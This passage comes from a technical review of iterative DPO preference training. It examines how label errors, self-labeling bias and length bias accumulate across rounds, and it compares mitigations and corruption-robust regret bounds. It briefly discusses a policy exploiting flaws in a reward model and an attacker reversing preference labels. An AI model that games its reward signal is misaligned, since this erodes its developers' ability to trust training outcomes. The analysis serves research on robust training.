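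Shen and colleagues found that winning and losing answers were more alike when the model had written both, with an average similarity of 0.86 instead of 0.64. They suspect that the reward model can't rank such similar answers accurately, and that DPO changes the model too much when training it to separate them. A simpler explanation is that a labeler's bias toward length does the most harm when answers are close in quality.

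They then split a fixed total number of pairs into different numbers of rounds and updated the reference model after each round. More rounds with fewer pairs each gave better and more stable results, but the length problem was worse than in the single-round runs. The iterative runs involved more training steps, so the worse length problem doesn't prove that length errors compounded.

A rough comparison gives a similar result. Another Mistral model, which Snorkel AI had trained iteratively with the same reward model and prompts from the same dataset, wrote answers averaging 2,736 characters. That was about a quarter longer than after the single round of training on self-written answers, but the two training methods differed in other ways. Shen and colleagues also found that stronger starting models generally had less trouble with length.

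Length doesn't have to grow, as the later Meta-Rewarding experiment showed with its length correction.

### Reversing a known share of labels

Fu and Xue ran the experiment that most closely matches the theory's assumptions about random flips. They first trained Llama-3.2-3B to imitate good answers, then ran three rounds of DPO at τ = 0.1 with a moving reference. Round one used human preferences from a dataset published by Anthropic. In later rounds, the current model wrote new answers, and they ranked these with UltraRM-13B, which they treated as a gold reward model. In every round, they reversed each label with a fixed probability.

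GPT-4.1-nano then compared each model's answers with those of the model before DPO, so 50% means no change. The table shows the win rates.

| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% |

When 50% of the labels were wrong, they contained no information, and the model hardly changed over three rounds. When 70% were wrong, the average label consistently favored the worse output, and the model was 0.8 points below its starting level after round one, 3.3 after round two and 7.2 after round three. Both results match the theory for a moving reference, in which independent errors largely cancel while a repeated error adds up.

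The results with 10% and 30% of labels flipped fit less well. Most labels were still correct, so the flips should have slowed the improvement without reversing it. Instead, both models' win rates fell by about two points in round three. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so either drop could be due to chance.

However, other measures of the 10% run also fell in round three. The win rate on prompts from a different dataset dropped from 57.4% to 51.1%. A length-corrected win rate against GPT-4.1-nano dropped from 28.7% to 23.4%. The average gold reward rose from 0.582 before DPO to 0.621 after round two, then fell to 0.589.

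Fu and Xue attribute this decline to label noise that accumulates through the reference model. Their data can't confirm this, because they report these other measures only for the 10% run, and the same decline might have occurred without flipped labels. The fall in gold reward does rule out the explanation that the policy was exploiting flaws in the gold reward model. That model also supplied the training labels from round two on, so exploiting its flaws would have raised the score.

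In the mathematics experiment by Rao and colleagues, where false "0" answers were a repeated error, accuracy with two attempts per problem fell by 0.9, 2.3 and 4.1 points in successive rounds. The losses grew each round, as they would if the error compounded.

But with 16 attempts, which let in far more false answers, accuracy rose from 19.5% to 20.8% over the first three rounds and then fell to 19.1%. Even with correct labels, accuracy in that setting fell from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth. So the accelerating loss didn't track the number of false answers in the training data, and a single series of four points is weak evidence for compounding.

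### A labeler that makes its own mistakes

Artificial flips don't depend on what the answers say, but a real labeler tends to repeat the same kinds of mistakes. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, tested this by having a small language model supervise a larger one. The small model wrote the examples for the larger model's initial training. In each round of DPO, a second version of the small model then chose which of two answers from the larger model it judged better.

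Over several rounds, DPO improved the larger model little or not at all on school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction following, and sometimes made it worse. On the mathematics problems, Ye and colleagues also replaced half or all of the labels with correct ones, obtained by checking answers against known solutions. DPO improved the larger model when all the labels were correct.

The best penalty depended on label quality. With correct labels, a smaller τ consistently gave better results. As the share of labels from the small model rose, a small τ did more and more harm. When all the labels came from the small model, the trained model improved only within a narrow range of large τ. A strong penalty also prevented the large changes that the model needed to unlearn mistakes from its initial training. This is the tradeoff from the previous section, measured with a labeler whose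 errors are probably systematic.

Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison with people, who had between 30 seconds and a minute to choose between two answers from a 70-billion-parameter model. They ran two rounds of 1,000 comparisons each. The model improved slowly with a strong penalty, and with a weak one it improved quickly and then leveled off. They note that this looked more like their simulations with reliable labels than those with unreliable ones, so the time limit may not have made people wrong often enough.

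These results show that a poor labeler can cancel the benefit of preference training. They are weaker evidence that errors compound, since a model can also stop improving once it has learned all it can from the labels.

### Tracking bias from round to round

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, studied which qualities a model's answers tend to have as training continues. They defined 25 qualities, such as clarity and conciseness, in five groups: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on 10,000 labeled pairs, then continued training it on four sets of 5,000 prompts each.

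One study compared two versions of the training loop. In one, PairRM labeled every pair. In the other, the previous round's policy labeled the pairs using the score implicit in DPO, always picking the answer it scored higher. GPT-4o then inferred which qualities the models favored. In both versions, the mix of qualities moved further and further from that of the model after its initial DPO training. Bias can therefore build up with either an outside labeler or the model's own scores. But a change in the mix isn't necessarily an error, and the measurement depends on GPT-4o's judgment.

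No published experiment appears to have used trusted labels to measure how an AI judge's bias changes over several rounds. The nearest result is from the Meta-Rewarding experiment, where the model showed a growing position bias when it compared its own gradings. Wu and colleagues didn't measure the effect of that bias on the model's choices between answers.

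## Methods meant to stop errors from accumulating

Restarting from the initial model, pooling comparisons across rounds and holding the reference policy fixed all limit how much errors accumulate, as earlier sections showed. Four other methods change the reference policy, the training pairs or what developers do with the comparisons. The researchers who proposed them all cite unreliable labels as the reason, but only Fu and Xue reversed labels at known rates to test their method. Theorists have also designed online algorithms that provably bound the harm from a limited number of wrong labels.

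### Merging the models of successive rounds

Fu and Xue's method, TPMM-DPO, uses a merged model as the reference policy for each new round of DPO. Its parameters are a weighted average of those of all the models saved from earlier rounds. A short training run adjusts only the mixing proportions, so that the merged model gives preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. An extra term pushes the proportions toward even, because otherwise nearly all the weight tends to go to one saved model.

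They tested this with the random flips from the previous section. The table shows win rates against the pre-DPO model after three rounds.

| Labels reversed | Previous model as reference | Merged model as reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.9% | 70.8% | 6.9 |
| 10% | 59.7% | 68.4% | 8.7 |
| 30% | 53.2% | 58.9% | 5.7 |
| 50% | 49.0% | 50.1% | 1.1 |
| 70% | 42.8% | 46.4% | 3.6 |

Fu and Xue conclude that merging reduces the accumulation of noise. But merging gained 6.9 points with no flipped labels, so most of the gain probably comes from something else. They chose the strength of the evenness term by comparing win rates for six settings, which ranged from 63.0% to 68.4%, and reported the best. With 10% of labels flipped, a plain average of the saved models reached 63.7%, and the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, which uses the flip rate, reached 65.9%.

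The recursion from the section on frozen labelers shows what merging should do. Suppose that the merge weights all saved models equally, including the starting model, and that averaging parameters acts like averaging log-probabilities. If g is the shift from one round, the total shift in the log-odds after T rounds is

D_T = g · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T)

A repeated error whose effect in one round is g keeps growing, but very slowly. It reaches 1.8g after three rounds, 2.9g after ten and 5.2g after a hundred, compared with 3g, 10g and 100g under a fully moving reference. A bad batch of labels in round s leaves 1/(s + 1) of its effect in every later round, instead of all of it.

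The results with 70% flips, which act as a repeated error, fit this explanation, since merging cut the loss from 7.2 points to 3.6. But the same arithmetic applies to correct preferences, so merging should also have slowed the improvement with clean labels, and instead it sped it up. Fu and Xue ran no test that would explain why.

### Replaying the original comparisons

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) present DICE in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. The model labels its own answers, but half of each round's training pairs come from the data on which it first learned preferences.

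DICE starts from a model that has been through one round of DPO. In each further round, the model writes 16 answers to every prompt. DICE scores each answer with the reward implicit in the previous round of DPO, minus a penalty for each character. It pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, then trains on a mix of these pairs and original ones, using the latest model as both the starting point and the reference.

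The researchers ran two rounds on a Mistral-based model with 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Source of pairs | Mistral, round 1 | Mistral, round 2 | Llama, round 1 | Llama, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 13.4% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
| Model's own written grades | 15.4% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
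| DICE | 19.0% | 20.7% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

The starting models scored 12.7% and 18.2%. The length penalty explains much of the gain. Without it, winning answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than losing ones, and with it the difference was 21. In the first round, the Mistral model scored 18.9% with the length penalty alone, 15.9% with replay alone and 19.0% with both, so adding replay to the penalty made almost no difference in that round. Over two rounds, the researchers tried five shares of original data, and one half worked best.

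They assumed the self-made labels contained errors rather than injecting any. On 500 pairs, the labels agreed with GPT-4o's choices 69.8% of the time. A separate reward model trained on the same data agreed 62.4% of the time, and one trained on 555,000 comparisons agreed 65.6%. They did not report how this agreement changed over the rounds.

A calculation shows how replay could limit an error. Let Δ_t be the change in the log-odds of B over A in round t. DICE's scores measure the latest change, so if the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with those scores, self-labeling alone repeats that change in every later round. If a share γ of the pairs is original, and the original labels call for a change of Δ_0, then for small margins

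Δ_(t+1) = (1 − γ) · Δ_t + γ · Δ_0

Without replay, an error e in one round's labels adds another e in every later round. With γ = ½, it adds e/2, then e/4 and so on, for a total of 2e including the original error. This holds only where the original pairs compare the same kinds of answers as the new ones. DICE also takes larger steps because it always picks the highest- and lowest-scoring answers instead of drawing labels at random.

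Replay can't remove errors in the original labels. Those errors are part of Δ_0, and because the reference model changes, every round adds them again. The DICE researchers describe the original data as human preferences, but the ratings in that dataset, UltraFeedback, came from GPT-4, so GPT-4's biases would be among the errors. The researchers also report no continuous improvement beyond three rounds, and write that a poor first round of DPO can make the whole process collapse.

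### Dropping pairs the labeler is unsure about

Developers can also leave out the pairs most likely to have wrong labels. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) do this in *Self-Evolutionary Large Language Models Through Uncertainty-Enhanced Preference Optimization* by adding a third model, the estimator, to the policy and the reward model. The estimator reads a prompt and two answers and predicts whether the answer labeled as better really is better.

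In each round, the policy generates several answers to each new prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the developers pair high-ranked answers with low-ranked ones. The estimator makes ten predictions for each pair, each with different random parts of its network switched off (Monte Carlo dropout). Pairs are more likely to enter the training set if their ten predictions agree. The method measures disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the ten predictions.

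This measure catches only some errors. If five of the ten predictions give the supposed winner a 90% chance of being better and the other five give it 10%, the measure is 0.37 and the pair is less likely to be used. But if all ten predictions are 90%, the measure is zero even when they are all wrong, which might happen if the estimator favors long answers as the reward model does. The measure is also zero if all ten are 50%, so a pair counts as fully reliable even when the estimator gives no indication of which answer is better.

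Wang and colleagues also change the DPO loss to give some weight to the reversed label when a pair seems unreliable. As printed, their formula gives the reversed label at least half the weight for every pair, which would cancel or reverse the training signal. This is probably a misprint, since their models improved.

They measured label errors instead of injecting them, using 200 pairs with known labels from each of three datasets to compare ways of selecting pairs. They report that their method lowered the error rate by more than 20% compared with random selection. Choosing the pair with the largest gap in reward scores gave most of that benefit, since their method lowered the error rate by only a little over 3% compared with that simple rule.

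After three rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had a length-corrected win rate of 13.0% on AlpacaEval 2, against 9.1% after ordinary DPO. Without the estimator, the rate was 10.8%. In direct comparisons with the model before DPO, the win rate was 69.9% after one round, 71.5% after two and 70.2% after three. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so these three rates are too close to show a trend. On two mathematics benchmarks, accuracy changed by less than half a point between rounds.

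### Correcting the examples instead of training on the comparisons

Ye and colleagues use the comparisons to repair the example answers that the model imitates before preference training. They call this iterative label refinement. One round has four steps:

1. Split the example answers into two halves and train a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it did not see, so that it can't simply repeat mistakes it has memorized.
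3. Have the labeler compare each new answer with the existing one, and replace the existing answer if the new one wins. At most 15% of the answers change per round, starting with those on which the labeler is most confident.
4. Train a new model from the original pretrained model on the whole corrected set.

The errors came from the same small models as in the DPO experiments, not from artificial flips. Over six rounds, refinement beat DPO in all four combinations of task and model size tested. After one round, it had also moved the model much further from its starting point than DPO had, without the decline that DPO showed at a small τ. On school mathematics, the share of correct example answers rose steadily.

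The comparisons were necessary. When Ye and colleagues replaced the same share of examples in each round without asking the labeler, performance fell.

They write that the data improve as long as the labeler picks the better answer more than half the time. This is exact only if the new answers are as accurate as the old ones. Let a be the share of existing answers that are right, b the share of new answers that are right, and q the chance that the labeler picks the right answer when only one of the two is right. If these are independent, replacement raises accuracy when

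b/(1 − b) · q/(1 − q) > a/(1 − a)

If 70% of the existing answers and 60% of the new ones are right, the labeler must pick the right answer over a wrong one more than 61% of the time for accuracy to rise. If 60% of the new answers are right and the labeler picks correctly 60% of the time, accuracy stops rising at 69%. Random labeling mistakes therefore lower the accuracy at which the data settle, but they don't add up from round to round.

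Labeling bias can still compound. On problems where the labeler picks the wrong answer most of the time, each round can replace right examples with wrong ones. The next pair of models learns from the wrong examples and makes more such mistakes. Starting from the original pretrained model doesn't prevent this, because the errors are in the data. A labeler that unfairly favors the existing answers does less harm, since it only blocks replacements.

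Ye and colleagues also tried refinement in a two-round study with human workers, who first wrote 1,000 example answers in one to two minutes each. One worker described a random forest, a machine learning method, as a natural forest missing from maps, and another worker chose the model's correct explanation over that answer. Refinement again improved the model more than DPO did at any of four values of τ. The workers chose fewer of the model's answers in the second round, which might mean that the gains shrink, but two rounds are too few to tell.

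### Online algorithms with a guarantee

The performance measure in this theory is regret, the total gap over T comparisons between the best policy and the policy the learner used each time. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average gap shrinks toward zero.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that runs a policy in each round, after which a labeler compares the result with a fixed reference example. An attacker sees each correct label and can reverse up to C of the T labels. The true reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and the learner has to find the weights.

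The learner fits these weights to all comparisons so far and keeps a set of rewards that are still plausible. It then runs the policy that would do best under the most favorable reward in the set, so it tries options that might be good until the evidence rules them out.

To limit the attacker's influence, the learner gives each comparison a weight before it sees the label. Let u be its uncertainty about the result it is about to have judged. The weight is

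min(1, χ/u)

where χ is a threshold set in advance. A label matters most when the learner has seen few similar results, and the rule reduces its influence in exactly those cases. Suppose there is only one feature and u = 1/√(1 + n), where n is the total weight of earlier comparisons. With χ = 0.1, the first label gets a weight of 0.1, and labels get full weight once n reaches 99.

Measured relative to the learner's uncertainty, each reversed label can then shift the estimate by at most χ, and C of them by at most χC. The learner widens its set of plausible rewards by that amount, so the true reward very probably stays inside it. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for the slope of the preference curve, the regret is at most about

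d · √(T/v) + d · C/v

Ni and Lai judge a policy by the average of its worst outcomes. The share of outcomes counted is v, so v = 1 gives the ordinary average. The loss from the attack is proportional to the number of reversed labels and, apart from logarithmic factors, does not grow with T. If only the worst fifth of outcomes counts, the first term is 2.2 times as large and the second is five times as large, because an attacker can concentrate on the rare outcomes that matter.

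The algorithm was tested in a small simulation with nine policies, four possible outcomes and four kinds of attack that reversed labels. With 20 reversed labels in 6,000 rounds, its average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that allowed for corruption but weighted all labels equally. A third version, which ignored corruption, sometimes had lower regret than the two that allowed for it because it explored less. But with 80 reversed labels, its set of plausible rewards excluded the true reward in every trial, so its guarantee no longer held.

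### Many small errors instead of a few reversed labels

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, replace the count of reversed labels with a total deviation. In each round, M labelers compare the learner's result with that of a fixed reference policy. Each labeler may prefer the learner's result with a probability that differs from the ideal one, and W is the most that these differences can add up to over T rounds. With a similar weighting rule, the regret is of order

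√(T/M) + W

if the learner already knows how its actions affect the situations it meets. More labelers reduce the first term, which comes from chance, but not the second. Once W is larger than √(T/M), hiring more of them doesn't help in the worst case.

No algorithm can avoid the second term. Suppose one of two answers truly wins with probability 1/2 + W/T and the other with probability 1/2, but the labelers choose at random. Their choices deviate from the true probabilities by at most W in total, and the labels contain no information about which answer is better, so the learner picks the worse answer about half the time and loses about W/2 in total.

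The weighting matters more as T grows. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which a learner that treats all labels as unbiased has regret of order W√T. With T = 10,000, W = 100 and one labeler, the weighted algorithm's regret is of order 200, while the unweighted one's can reach 10,000, the largest possible value. They give proofs but no experiments.

Both algorithms need a limit on the total error, C or W, in advance. If the true total is larger, the guarantee may fail. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) proves related limits for a single fixed dataset, where errors cannot accumulate over rounds.

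### Why the errors don't compound there

In these algorithms, each wrong label is added to the data once, and its share of the data shrinks as more comparisons are added. In every round, the learner estimates the same true reward from all of its data, or in Shi and colleagues' algorithm from a weighted sample that approximates all of it. In the simplest case, with one feature, C reversed labels shift the estimate by about C/t after t comparisons. If the loss in each round is about as large as that shift, the total loss over T rounds is about C · ln T. The bounds in the theorems are stated without the logarithmic factor.

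DPO with a moving reference carries each round's error forward in full, because the next round's labels contain no information about which part of the new reference came from a mistake.

Comparing every result with the same reference example or policy also helps. Labels from every round then measure the same quantity, so later labels can correct earlier ones.

### What a self-labeled loop breaks

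The limit on total error is the first assumption to fail. A model that grades its own answers and prefers the worse of two repeats that mistake in every round where such answers appear. In the earlier example, where the labeler overrates length by 1.5, the better answer should win 73% of the time but wins only 38%. If all comparisons were like this one, the total error W would be about 0.35T, and the regret bound would grow in proportion to T and guarantee nothing. Even a frozen reward model breaks this assumption if it has a constant bias.

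Shi and colleagues let the deviations depend on everything that has happened so far, so a change in the labeler does not in itself violate their assumptions. But they require the total deviation to stay below W whatever the learner does. In a self-labeled loop with positive feedback, drift in the policy makes the labels worse, so no such limit can be set in advance.

The loop also doesn't estimate one fixed true reward, because its labels come from the model's current scores, which change with each round of training. Keeping all the pairs from every round wouldn't fix this, because they contain only the model's own past judgments. Fitting them would recover a kind of average of those judgments, with no evidence about whether they were right.

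Unlike both algorithms, ordinary preference training also doesn't explore deliberately. If a wrong label makes the policy seldom write a good answer, the labeler has few chances to correct the mistake. The online learner would keep trying that answer until its set of plausible rewards ruled it out.

Loops in which people label new answers in every round come closer to meeting the assumptions behind these worst-case bounds, especially if developers pool the comparisons. But with one labeler and T = 10,000 comparisons, label errors do less harm than unavoidable chance variation only if W, the total deviation from the true win rates, is below about 100, or an average of one percentage point per comparison. Randomly flipping 20% of labels causes a deviation of nine points when the true win rate is 73%. Such flips only shrink the margin between the two answers, though, so the bounds are far too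 pessimistic for them, and a training loss that corrects for the flip rate suits them better.
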